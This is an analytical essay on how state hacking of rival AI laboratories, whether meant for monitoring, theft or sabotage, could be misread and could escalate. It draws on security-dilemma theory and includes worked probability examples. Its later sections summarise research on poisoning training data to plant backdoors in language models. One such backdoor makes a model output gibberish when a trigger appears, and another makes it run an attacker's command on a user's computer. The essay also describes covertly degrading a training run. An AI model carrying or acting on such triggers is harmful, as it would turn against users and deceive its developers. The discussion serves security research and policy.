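# The cybersecurity dilemma in monitoring rival AI laboratories

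## Background on the security dilemma, network intrusion and AI laboratories

A government that breaks into a foreign AI laboratory's network to monitor it also gains the means to steal or damage the laboratory's work, and those who find the intruder can't easily tell which it intended. This is the cybersecurity dilemma in monitoring AI laboratories. Suppose a laboratory discovers a foreign foothold (access that an intruder keeps for later use) in the network that manages its largest training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new AI model. The intruder has read some files and, as far as anyone can tell, changed nothing. The laboratory's engineers can close the hole and look for others, but their government has the harder job of deciding what the foothold was for. Perhaps a rival wanted to learn how capable the next model would be, to copy it, or to be able to ruin the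 run in a future crisis. The last purpose might call for a much stronger response than a diplomatic complaint, but the traces on the laboratory's machines may look much the same in every case.

### The security dilemma

The general problem is older than computer networks. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, started from groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group must protect itself, so it gathers power. That makes the others less safe, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues even if no group wants war.

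Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, put it more compactly: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but a navy is different. Britain needed one big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, British leaders saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. (Jervis thinks they were half right. They often forgot that German colonies and trade were already hostages to the British fleet.)

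Jervis also explained why the dilemma is worse for some states than for others. A state that could survive being cheated or surprised can wait to see what its rival does, but one that couldn't has reason to act on the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could take a fairly relaxed view of trouble on the Continent, while Austria, with strong neighbors on all sides, could not. This kind of vulnerability matters a lot for AI because some people believe a state that falls behind might never catch up.

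In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the political scientist Ben Buchanan (2017) applied the security dilemma to computer networks. He argued that states have defensive reasons to break into each other's systems, and that doing so threatens the state whose systems are entered. A review of the book in Lawfare noted that networks differ from older fields of espionage in that a satellite can watch a missile base from orbit, but a spy has to enter a network to get a similar view of it.

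### What an intrusion can be for

An intruder may be in a network to collect intelligence, prepare an attack, or carry one out. Collecting intelligence means reading or copying data. Preparing an attack means learning how the system could be broken and securing a way back in. Carrying out an attack means disrupting, corrupting or destroying data or systems.

The US military once used a single term, "computer network exploitation", for both collecting intelligence and preparing for hostilities. *Joint Terminology for Cyberspace Operations* (an undated memorandum from about 2010 by General Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) gave the preparatory work separate names. It defines preparation as a "non-intelligence" activity that includes finding a system's weaknesses by identifying how it is configured, and taking steps to assure access to or control of the system once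 hostilities begin.

Purpose separates the categories here. Spies and attackers both map networks and install back doors so they can return, so a defender who has found only the mapping and the back door has little evidence of the intruder's purpose. The memorandum's definition of a cyber attack makes the distinction harder to draw, because it allows for a long gap between an attack's delivery and its effect. Idle software in a training cluster could be a spy's tool between uses, or an attack that has been delivered but not yet triggered. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, published a roundtable on Buchanan's book that makes a similar point: software used for espionage can easily be used for attack.

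Cartwright's entry on "hostile intent" permits a commander to infer intent partly from the technical attributes of an activity that falls short of a hostile act. Under such a rule, an intruder's capabilities count as evidence of its intentions. It is hard for outsiders to check whether the Pentagon still defines its terms this way. According to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines 'expeditionary cyberspace operations'* (2023), the revised doctrine of December 2022 is unclassified, but only people with Defense Department access cards can read it.

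Nitro Zeus, a US contingency plan for a conflict with Iran, is a real case of preparation, as far as the public record goes. Buchanan described it in an interview with Defense One (2017). The United States had reportedly done a fair amount of groundwork inside Iranian networks to have options if war came. Buchanan asked what the Iranians would have thought if they had found it. They might have recognized a plan for later, or feared an imminent attack and escalated.

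Spying on an AI laboratory, unlike spying on a power grid, can give the intruder the capability itself. Copying files is collection by any of these definitions, even if the files are the finished model. "Only spying" therefore covers everything from reading a researcher's email to acquiring the product of a rival's largest investment, and a government could reasonably treat the two very differently.

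### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier AI project, meaning one at the leading edge of what AI can do, combines office work and software development with a very large industrial plant. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists laboratories, data centers and chip factories as the infrastructure that limits which states could attempt the most advanced systems.

A laboratory's internal messages, documents and meeting notes record what it plans to train and when, what managers expect of the model, and what has gone wrong. Its code includes the programs that train the model and the tests that measure the result. The training data are the text, images, software and worked problems from which the model learns, and choosing and cleaning them is a large part of the work of developing a model.

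The training run brings these together. Thousands of chips process the data in small batches, and after each batch the software slightly adjusts the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. At intervals the system saves a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint, so that the run can resume from there after a hardware failure. Management software assigns work to the chips, restarts whatever fails and logs progress. Anyone with a copy of the final weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training takes place in one or more data centers, which need cooling and roughly as much power as a town, or more.

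A foreign government can learn about some of this from outside. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and power consumption gives a rough ceiling on the amount of computation. This evidence doesn't reveal whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. To find out, a government would want staff communications, test results, and the run's logs and settings. It would need the weights only if it meant to test or use the model itself. The systems that record how a run is going tend to sit close to the systems that control it, which makes it hard for monitoring to look harmless.

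A developer can also learn from a rival's model without breaking into its network. In distillation, the developer asks the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reported that three US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. Distillation can transfer a good deal of skill, but it works only on models the developer can query, so it provides little warning about a model still in training.

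### Why governments want to watch

One motive is fear of a decisive lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the worry that AI might improve itself so fast that whoever gets there first gains an irreversible advantage, perhaps even over a rival's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman assume this premise for the sake of argument, without defending it, and conclude that a state that believed it would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and would think espionage and even military intervention justified. Others dispute the premise. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent, and other writers who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. But belief in the premise is enough to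 create the dilemma, even if the premise is false, because a government that thinks it must not come second is in Austria's position rather than Britain's and will have little patience with ambiguous signs.

A government might also fear that its rival will lose control of an AI system it builds. Rendall and colleagues treat this as the new danger in an AI race, alongside the familiar ones of being overtaken and of starting a war. A system that escapes its makers' control wouldn't necessarily stay within their borders, so even a state with no wish to lead the race has this reason to monitor its rival. A government with this fear would look less at the size of the rival's next model than at how the model behaves in tests and whether its makers take the results seriously.

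Both fears would matter less if governments could check on each other openly, but they have no agreed way to do so for frontier AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles and that tests of a model's abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Katzke and Futerman propose a verification regime, which they think is feasible because a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. That description seems to fit a secret state program much better than today's frontier AI companies, which sell their models to the public. Without inspections, governments fall back on spying. Some strategists would go further and have governments deliberately threaten sabotage, under the 2025 proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

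Ordinary commercial and military rivalry is enough to motivate most of today's spying, even without fears about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they see little sign so far that China is bent on racing to build it.

### Who is watching whom

Rendall and colleagues place the United States and China at the forefront of AI development. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest publicly released models. The leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are some months behind.

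American officials have described China's side of the spying for years. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology. In December the National Security Agency warned that foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" AI companies, according to Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. A few days earlier, news broke that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI-driven tool called Artex to enter sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters story. Beijing routinely denies such accusations. The story is relevant to the security of AI laboratories because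 an attacker who can enter an intelligence agency can probably enter a company.

An earlier version of the same story, The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, relayed a Financial Times report that the leading laboratories are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organization. The scale grades how capable an attacker a laboratory can keep away from its model weights. Reuters could not confirm the Financial Times report. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessment without access to Anthropic's systems.

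Evidence of US spying on Chinese companies is thinner but, unusually, comes from a US intelligence official. In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said publicly that the United States was widening its espionage against China, and that information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology could count as intelligence for the agency. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) give the fullest accounts here, but both outlets are Chinese state media and have an interest in making the remarks sound bad. *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, is more cautious and says Ellis "implied" that US agencies were spying on Beijing. Ellis does not mention breaking into a training cluster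 in any of these accounts, and espionage can mean recruiting an employee. China's Commerce Ministry nevertheless demanded that the spying stop at once and, Xinhua reported, claimed "the firm will and ample means" to respond. Chinese laboratories that find intruders in the near future will have Ellis's remarks in mind when they interpret the intrusion.

### What the evidence has to settle

How often would a government misread monitoring by intrusion, and what would happen then? It helps to break this up. Suppose that states make $N$ intrusions a year into foreign AI laboratories purely to watch. Defenders find a share $d$ of them. The victim's government takes a share $m$ of those for preparation to sabotage, and responds to a share $e$ of its misreadings with something more severe than the intrusion itself. The expected number of escalations a year is then

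$$N \times d \times m \times e.$$

With invented values of 40, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05, the formula gives 0.1 a year, or one a decade. If a crisis doubled both $m$ and $e$, the rate would be one every two and a half years. Nobody knows the real values, and the formula leaves out other possibilities, such as the victim blaming the wrong state. The victim may also misread an intrusion in the other direction, dismissing real preparation for sabotage as routine spying, which could be damaging too.

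Several kinds of evidence bear on these quantities, all indirectly. Theory can show that states that mean no harm may misread each other, but not how often they do. Technical analysis can establish what a given kind of access allows, but not what the person holding it wants. The public knows only about intrusions that somebody detected and chose to disclose, and most of the well-studied ones hit infrastructure or government networks. Known cases in which investigators blamed the wrong party are also a biased sample, because a mistake enters the record only if someone later corrects it. Researchers can vary the circumstances in experiments and war games, but the players don't face real consequences for their choices. Datasets of past cyber incidents cover real decisions by governments, but almost none of those decisions concerned a target whose loss might have shifted the balance of power.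 The conduct of laboratories and governments shows what they are willing to give up for protection, but the same defenses keep out thieves and saboteurs, so it's hard to tell which they fear. Past arms control and cyber agreements show what rivals have accepted, but mostly for weapons that a satellite could count or promises that nobody could check.

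## The theoretical case that spying on networks looks like preparing to attack

### How Buchanan's argument runs

Buchanan's argument starts with how long it takes to prepare a serious cyber attack. A state can design, build and test a missile at home, but code meant to break a particular plant has to fit that plant's machines and software, so the attacker first has to get into the network to find out what they are. Hilary Hurd, reviewing the book for the Modern War Institute (2017), lists the eight stages Buchanan counts: choosing a target, developing the tools, getting authorization, entering the network, setting up a channel for commands, moving through the network to the machines that matter, triggering the attack and confirming that it worked. Most of the effort goes into gaining useful access rather than into the attack itself.

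Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, followed months if not years of reconnaissance in Iranian networks. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham point out that the finished code would have been no use against North Korea's centrifuges. A government that waits for a crisis before starting this kind of work will almost certainly be too late. So it goes in early, even if it only wants the option of attacking and hopes never to use it. (Attacks that merely flood a website with traffic need no such preparation, but they don't achieve much either.)

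Governments also have a defensive reason to break into foreign networks. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency broke into the computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions. It learned whom they had hacked, whom they meant to hack next and which tools they used. This helped it protect American networks. Buchanan accepts that the purpose was defensive but doubts that the Chinese would have seen it that way if they had found out.

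A state that finds an intruder has some clues about what the intruder intends. One who arrived during a crisis and made little effort to hide may intend to act soon. Small test attacks, or a burst of traffic between the intruder and the code it has planted, could also be signs of a coming attack. The choice of network is another clue. Breaking into a power station's controls suggests more than spying, since they hold few secrets worth stealing. But Buchanan and Cunningham think none of this is conclusive, because the burst of traffic may come from an ordinary spy collecting files, and an attack may come with no burst at all. The choice of network is almost no help when the target is an AI laboratory, because a laboratory has so much worth stealing.

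Even if a defender correctly concludes that an intruder is only reading files, the intruder can later use the same access to delete them. Hackers wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company with no more access than a defensive spy would need, and there is some evidence that the first Ukrainian blackout, in 2015, began as espionage.

Spies also break things by accident. Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, mentions a 2012 internet outage across Syria, reportedly caused by an American espionage operation that went wrong. The story comes from Snowden and is hard to check, but even if it doubted this account, a laboratory with thousands of chips in the middle of a training run would have reason to worry about clumsy intruders.

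A victim that discovers an intrusion may conclude that the intruder is keeping its options open and expel it, or it may fear an imminent attack and strike first. Buchanan expects the choice to depend on how much the victim trusts the other state, how important the network is and how threatening the victim finds intrusions in general. Victims often respond with more hacking. When American officials discovered Moonlight Maze, a Russian espionage campaign of the late 1990s, the United States broke into Russian computers to learn more. This is a sensible response, but the other state may discover the new intrusion and misread it.

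In Buchanan's definition, states break into foreign networks to protect their own, whereas a government would watch a foreign AI laboratory for warning of what it was about to build. Rebecca Slayton, a reviewer in the ISSF roundtable on the book, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), thought the definition too narrow even for his own cases. The United States and Israel entered the networks of Iran's enrichment plants to delay a possible bomb, not to protect their own computers. Her correction makes the argument fit AI laboratories better, but she adds that states also break in for economic and military advantage, so a victim that assumes the worst about an intruder may be right.

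### Why older remedies fit networks badly

Security dilemmas are an old problem, and theorists have a fair idea of what eases them. Slayton's summary of the book describes four of these remedies and Buchanan's reasons for doubting each.

States can feel safe behind their defenses if defending is easier than attacking. But most officials believe that attacking is easier on networks, and Buchanan worries that this belief could push them to strike first. States can also avoid alarming each other if defensive tools look different from offensive ones, because they can then choose only the defensive ones. As Buchanan put it to Defense One, a neighbor's walls and towers are less alarming than its bombers. Firewalls are the closest thing a network has to a wall, but they don't stop every intrusion, so a state may still need to hack a rival for defensive reasons.

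States can also signal restraint, by treaty or by holding back on their own. But an intruder who wanted to do this would have to reveal where it was, and the victim would then lock it out. Its promise wouldn't be very credible anyway, because it could easily change its mind. Treaties are also hard to verify because code has almost no mass, as Kello (2017) notes in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*. The remaining remedy is democracy, on the theory that democracies are more open and less inclined to war. This doesn't apply between the United States and China, because China is not a democracy. Even among democracies, Buchanan suspects that misplaced confidence in their own political systems could make matters worse.

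Buchanan adds two difficulties of his own. In older rivalries, Kello explains, a state usually had reliable information about its rival's weapons, even when it doubted the rival's intentions. With hacking it is unsure of both. Buchanan thinks partial knowledge is the most dangerous kind: enough to know that the rival has an arsenal, too little to know what it can do. The other difficulty is that a security dilemma needs some accepted normal state of affairs, so that people can recognize a departure from it. The nuclear powers eventually worked out a shared sense of what missiles and missile defenses meant. They have very little of the sort for hacking, and nobody has settled what a normal amount of spying on an AI laboratory would be. (Buchanan does offer remedies, chiefly better basic defenses, more trust between the major powers and costly gestures of restraint.)

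### Jervis's four situations

Jervis built his theory on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether a state can tell a rival's offensive posture from a defensive one. The possible answers combine into four situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm like aggressors, and whoever strikes first gains | A milder dilemma: arming still alarms others, but states can afford to wait |
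| Postures look different | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; states get some warning | "Doubly stable": peaceful states can arm without alarming anyone |

Jervis thought that the milder dilemma described most of history, because fortifications and obstacles usually make attacking harder than defending. In the doubly dangerous situation, attack becomes the best way to protect what one has, so even a state that wants nothing new behaves like an aggressor, and crises turn into wars. He knew of no case that fitted this description completely. Europe before 1914 came closest, but he found it hard to explain why a series of earlier crises there had not led to war.

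AI laboratories belong in the top row of the table because an intruder needs much the same access to monitor a training run as to ruin one, and can switch between the two without telling anyone.

Whether offense or defense has the advantage is harder to determine. Slayton argues that it makes no sense to ask this about cyberspace as a whole, because the answer depends on who is attacking whom. Getting into a network connected to the internet is far easier than getting into an isolated one in a hostile country. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, and concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI will help. Several of these arguments apply to laboratories. The attacker needs to succeed only once and chooses when to attack, while the defender designs the network,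 can watch everything on it and can plan to recover from damage.

A laboratory that notices sabotage can recover by going back to a clean checkpoint and losing some time, but it can't recover from theft because it has no way to take back copied weights. If the disputed Financial Times report on the laboratories' security levels was right, a capable state can probably break in.

So the evidence favors offense for theft and is mixed for sabotage. Policymakers' beliefs are less mixed, and Buchanan replied to Slayton that beliefs are what matter. He agreed with her that offense has no general advantage, but said his argument only requires policymakers to think it does. As evidence that they do, he could cite President Obama, senior American commanders and Chinese military doctrine. Slayton had warned that some officials who claim offense has the advantage are also asking for bigger budgets, and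 that security companies profit from alarm. Those motives are a good reason to distrust the claim, but policymakers' belief in it can still start a crisis.

On balance, AI laboratories are in the doubly dangerous situation, where offense has the advantage and spying can't be distinguished from preparing to attack. The second condition is more certain than the first. Much stronger security would shift the advantage to defense, and a way of monitoring that couldn't also damage a training run would make spying distinguishable from preparing to attack.

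Late in his career, Jervis himself applied the scheme to hacking. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, called cyber conflict "perhaps quintuply dangerous". They added three conditions to the original two: the large number of players, the constant covert use of capabilities that states would once have kept in an arsenal, and a complexity that even experts cannot master. The number of players may matter less here, if only a few states can get deep into a frontier laboratory.

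### How a government can act on an unlikely threat

A small calculation, using numbers invented for illustration, shows why a government might respond forcefully to something it thinks is probably spying.

Suppose that 10% of the intruders in a laboratory's network are preparing sabotage and the rest are spying. Investigators find a back door and signs that someone has mapped the network. They would find these in 90% of sabotage cases and 80% of spying cases. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this intruder is preparing sabotage is

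$$p = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.09}{0.81} \approx 0.11.$$

The investigation has moved the estimate from 10% to about 11%, so it was nearly worthless as a guide to intent. Now suppose that successful sabotage would cost the government a loss $L$ of 100, in whatever units it likes, and that acting to prevent it costs $C = 8$. It acts if

$$p \times L > C.$$

Here the government acts even though spying is eight times as likely as sabotage, because the expected loss is about 11, which is more than 8. Its statistics are correct, and it needn't be paranoid to make this choice. It would have acted on the 10% alone, before seeing any evidence.

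The government acts when the probability reaches $C/L$, which is 8% here. If the loss were only 50, the threshold would be 16% and the government would leave the intruder's state alone. If the loss were 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.8%. This is the arithmetic behind Jervis's remark that states that value security above all else are sensitive to "even minimal threats". Someone who thinks the loser of an AI race can never catch up will set $L$ very high.

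Higher stakes also make the government harder to reassure. With a loss of 100, it would stand down if investigators found evidence about 1.3 times as likely to come from a spy as from a saboteur. With a loss of 1,000, the evidence would have to be about fourteen times as likely to come from a spy, and evidence that strong is scarce when spies and saboteurs use the same tools.

The example is too simple in two ways, and both make it too alarming. First, it treats "acting" as a single choice, but a government can start by expelling the intruder, which has little downside and threatens no one. If this removed three quarters of the danger, the expected loss would drop from 11 to about 3, and retaliation, which carries a loss of 8, would no longer be worthwhile. With 1,000 at stake, the remaining expected loss would be about 28, so retaliation would still be worthwhile. Buchanan and Cunningham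 point out that expelling an intruder and cleaning up a network take time, which leaders in a crisis don't have. A laboratory that can pause its run is better placed to do this than a military command that needs its network immediately.

The example also holds $C$ fixed while $L$ grows. If the rival can retaliate, perhaps backed by nuclear weapons, $C$ rises with $L$. If they rose in proportion, the threshold wouldn't change.

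### Objections and replies

Jon Lindsay made much the same point in the ISSF roundtable, arguing that high stakes can make backing down attractive. Buchanan assumes instead that higher stakes bring urgency and fear, and that escalation then makes sense. A state that discovers intruders deep in its military networks may learn that it would lose a war, which is a reason to make concessions. Buchanan's first chapter opens with an American U-2 that strayed over Soviet territory during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lindsay says this could have led to a world war but did not.

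Lindsay also argues that a careful intruder will usually prefer spying to sabotage. Hacking is very good for spying, and failed sabotage exposes the methods behind it, which ends the spying that relied on them. If he is right, the example's starting figure of 10% is too high. At 1%, the government with 100 at stake would face an expected loss of about 1 and do nothing. With 1,000 at stake, it would still act, because the expected loss would be about 11. Lindsay's argument may apply less well to AI, though. A spy values a foothold for what it will reveal later, and a government that thought its rival was months from an irreversible lead might put little weight on future intelligence.

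Joshua Rovner goes further than Lindsay and questions whether theories about war are the right place to start. In *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, Rovner (2019) sees most hacking between states as a continuation of the old rivalry between spy services. Such contests never really end, and the services expect to find each other's agents. On this view, an intrusion into a laboratory calls for counterintelligence. But two of the five activities in Rovner's contest are sabotaging the rival's capabilities and placing assets in advance for use in a conflict, so a victim could accept his whole account and still not know which of the five an intrusion was part of.

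Rovner's view is reassuring because, as he describes in Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, rival services in a long competition can reach quiet understandings about what is off limits, such as harming family members. If such understandings covered AI laboratories, an intruder would be much less frightening. But the laboratories are new targets, and a fast race might not leave time for the understandings to form. Michael Warner, a historian at the NSA and US Cyber Command, objects in the same collection that secrecy has always kept intelligence work small, while hacking is vast and can reach things a government cannot do without. The six contributors split almost evenly on whether cyber conflict is an intelligence contest at all.

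Rovner makes an exception for large attacks on critical infrastructure, which he thinks threats can deter because such attacks take a great deal of organization and would provoke a ferocious response. If governments come to treat frontier laboratories like critical infrastructure, an intruder is less likely to be a saboteur, and the 10% falls again. But a victim that mistook a spy for a saboteur would respond just as ferociously.

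Nina Kollars, another reviewer of Buchanan's book, thinks he pays too little attention to hackers outside government. Skilled people move in and out of government jobs, and Nye's introduction to the roundtable mentions Chinese hackers who worked for the army from nine to five and for themselves afterwards. Kollars suggests that a victim unsure whether a state was behind an intrusion might hold back. This seems plausible for AI companies, which face commercial rivals as well as foreign spies.

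Unequal capabilities are another reason for doubt, which Buchanan addresses in his book. A weak state already knows that a much stronger one can get into its networks, so it learns little from finding an intruder and has few ways to respond. He replies that many rivals are more evenly matched, and that rich states have so much to lose through their networks that they fear weaker intruders too. The objection therefore applies more to a superpower spying on a small country's laboratory than to the United States and China spying on each other. Buchanan and Cunningham chose those two states partly because their military strength was becoming more equal, which would leave China with fewer non-cyber reasons for restraint.

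Buchanan relies mainly on two episodes to support the claim that victims overreact. During Moonlight Maze, the Russians took files from unclassified networks and attacked nothing, yet the deputy secretary of defense told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". In the 1998 case known as Solar Sunrise, officials feared that Iraq was trying to cripple American deployments, but the culprits were three teenagers and a 20-year-old. Both episodes are good examples of misreading but weak examples of escalation, since the United States did not use force in either case. In terms of the previous section's formula, they suggest that $m$, the share of intrusions that victims misread, may be high, but they give no sign that $e$, the share of misreadings that lead to a more severe response, is high.

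Buchanan concedes that no state had answered hacking with a military strike when he wrote, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. Arguing against Rovner in 2017, he said that so much of the activity is secret that outsiders can't tell what is a response to what. He also thought the danger would come in a crisis, and there had been few. Healey and Jervis accept that since the Cold War hacking has eased tensions by giving leaders an option short of killing people, as when President Trump called off air strikes on Iran in 2019 and approved a cyber operation instead. But they think this may be due more to three fairly peaceful decades than to hacking itself, and like Buchanan they worry about an acute crisis, when the same tools would tempt leaders to strike first.

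By 2020 Buchanan was making more allowance for his critics' view. He and Cunningham describe four possible outcomes when a state finds an intruder during a crisis. Leaders might use force because the intrusion itself frightens them, or because they already had other reasons to fight and the intrusion tipped the balance. They might hold back because they don't think a cyber attack would hurt much, or because they take the threat seriously and still don't want a war. The outcome depends partly on who takes part in the decision. Specialists who regard an intrusion as routine may rank several levels below the generalists who find it shocking. If the intrusion is at an AI laboratory, the people who best understand the evidence may not work for the government.

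### What theory cannot settle

The security dilemma describes states that want only to be safe. Whether two particular rivals fit that description is a question of fact, and Jervis judged it more strictly than many of his readers did. In *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, the historian Francis Gavin recalls being stunned to realize that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. If that rivalry came from a real conflict of aims, an AI race might too, and better understanding would then do little to calm it.

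Understanding the dilemma may not help. Lindsay suggests that awareness of it "may help to disarm it", and Buchanan says this is why he wrote the book. But Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had grasped how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. The two views concern different lessons, and a government could easily learn both from the same briefing. Learning that intruders are often just spying gives it a reason to wait, but learning how easily someone could ruin its training run gives it a reason to hurry.

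Government writings don't settle the matter either. Buchanan and Cunningham found Chinese texts that recognize how hard it is to tell an attack from preparation for one, but none that discuss the escalation this might cause. The Chinese writers may have overlooked the danger, or they may have considered it and not been worried.

The example's 90% and 80% figures are easier to estimate. They represent how differently a spy and a saboteur behave once inside, which depends on which parts of a training cluster a saboteur would have to touch but a spy would not.

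## Technical analysis of what access to a training run allows

### Where the information sits

A government monitoring a foreign laboratory would probably want to know how large its next training run is, how far the run has progressed, how well the model does in tests and what the laboratory plans to use it for. Different systems hold this information, and an intruder could do far more damage from some than from others.

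Intended use is the least dangerous thing to look for. Plans are in messages, documents and contracts, mostly on office systems that don't control any chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, write that one undiscovered flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program is all a spy would need at most AI companies. Someone who reads an executive's messages can learn a lot about the next model without going near the training cluster. (Messages do sometimes contain passwords.)

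Summaries of test results are often stored in the same office systems. Detailed results tend to be stored closer to the model, because the programs that run the tests have to load it.

Engineers follow a run's progress through logs and graphs, especially graphs of the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data and should fall as training goes on. A laboratory can copy these graphs to a web page that has no control over the run, and an intruder who reached only that page could do little harm. To find the run's size and exact settings, which the graphs don't show, an intruder would look in the management software and the training code. Someone who wanted to stop or spoil the run would change the same software and code.

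### Reading and writing

Reading means viewing or copying a file, and writing means adding to, changing or deleting it. With most targets of espionage, reading does less harm than writing, but reading a laboratory's model weights is already theft. Changing the training data, the code or a saved checkpoint is sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to consider theft and sabotage about equally serious, since their example escalation ladder puts stealing weights and covertly damaging a training run on the same rung.

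Computers handle permission to read and permission to write separately, and a careful laboratory gives few accounts both. But intruders use whatever accounts they can get. The people who can see most of a training run are the engineers who keep it going, and their work also requires access to restart jobs, edit code and restore checkpoints. An intruder using an engineer's account can do all of this too.

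Even an intruder who only wants to spy usually has to write something to the target system, such as the code for a back door. The files the intruder reads may also contain credentials that make it possible to alter other systems later. Hendrycks and colleagues, describing how a state would disable a rival's project, put espionage first because saboteurs need it to choose their targets.

Some sabotage needs no access to a laboratory's systems. Laboratories collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can post, so even a laboratory that has never had an intruder can't be certain that its data are clean.

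### How small a change can matter

The best-known evidence on this comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into their training data. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. Each bad document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write normally until it met the phrase and then produce nonsense.

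The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one token (a word or piece of a word) in 620,000. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. If success depends on the number of documents instead, a large model's size does not protect it.

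However, producing nonsense on cue is about the simplest behavior to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a smaller experiment, they planted a switch from English to German, which further training on clean text slowly weakened. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behavior.

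A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled in part of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a more dangerous behavior, in which the model would run a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's computer when a trigger appeared. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text, and the behavior survived later post-training on clean data. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, an ordinary-looking trigger produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with only 10.5% for a rare string of symbols.

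That is about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents contained. But the largest model still sometimes ran the command when the poisoned share was one part in 200,000, or roughly 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the earlier study.

The two newer studies disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the planted behavior got stronger as models grew. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested text planted in public discussions to make models favor one named thing over another. The text had the intended effect before post-training, but larger models lost more of that effect during post-training. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, and the largest, with 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%. The results may differ because a general preference affects many answers,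 which may give later training more chances to correct it than to correct a reaction to one trigger, but this is a guess. All of these models are also much smaller than frontier models. Even 13 billion parameters is only about a thirtieth of the size of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

An intruder who can write to a laboratory's data store is more alarming than someone who can only post text on the web. Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training set, and that the number of documents matters less. The intruder can add that text directly, without relying on the laboratory to collect it from the web.

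But a planted behavior is a poor way to slow a rival down, because the poisoned models in these experiments worked about as well as clean ones. A state would plant one to use once the rival depended on the model. To slow the rival's project, the state would have to make the whole model worse.

### Sabotage that looks like ordinary failure

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that hackers could covertly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. They argue that this sabotage would be hard to detect because training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. Research on hardware faults partly supports this argument.

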